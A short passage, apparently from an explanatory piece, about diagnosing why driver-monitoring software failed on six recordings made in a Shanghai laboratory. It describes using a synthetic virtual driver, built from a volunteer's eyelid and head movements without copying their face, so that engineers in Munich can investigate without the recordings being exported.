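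The counts also don't show why the software failed on the six Chinese recordings. The cause could be the drivers' eyes, the position of the camera or the light in the Shanghai laboratory. Someone in Shanghai has to watch the clips, but the engineers who wrote the software may be in Munich. The local team could instead send them a clip of a virtual driver with the volunteer's eyelids and head movements, without copying the volunteer's face. If the software fails on the virtual driver too, the Munich engineers can start work on the fault. Otherwise, they will have to travel to Shanghai or arrange to export the six recordings.
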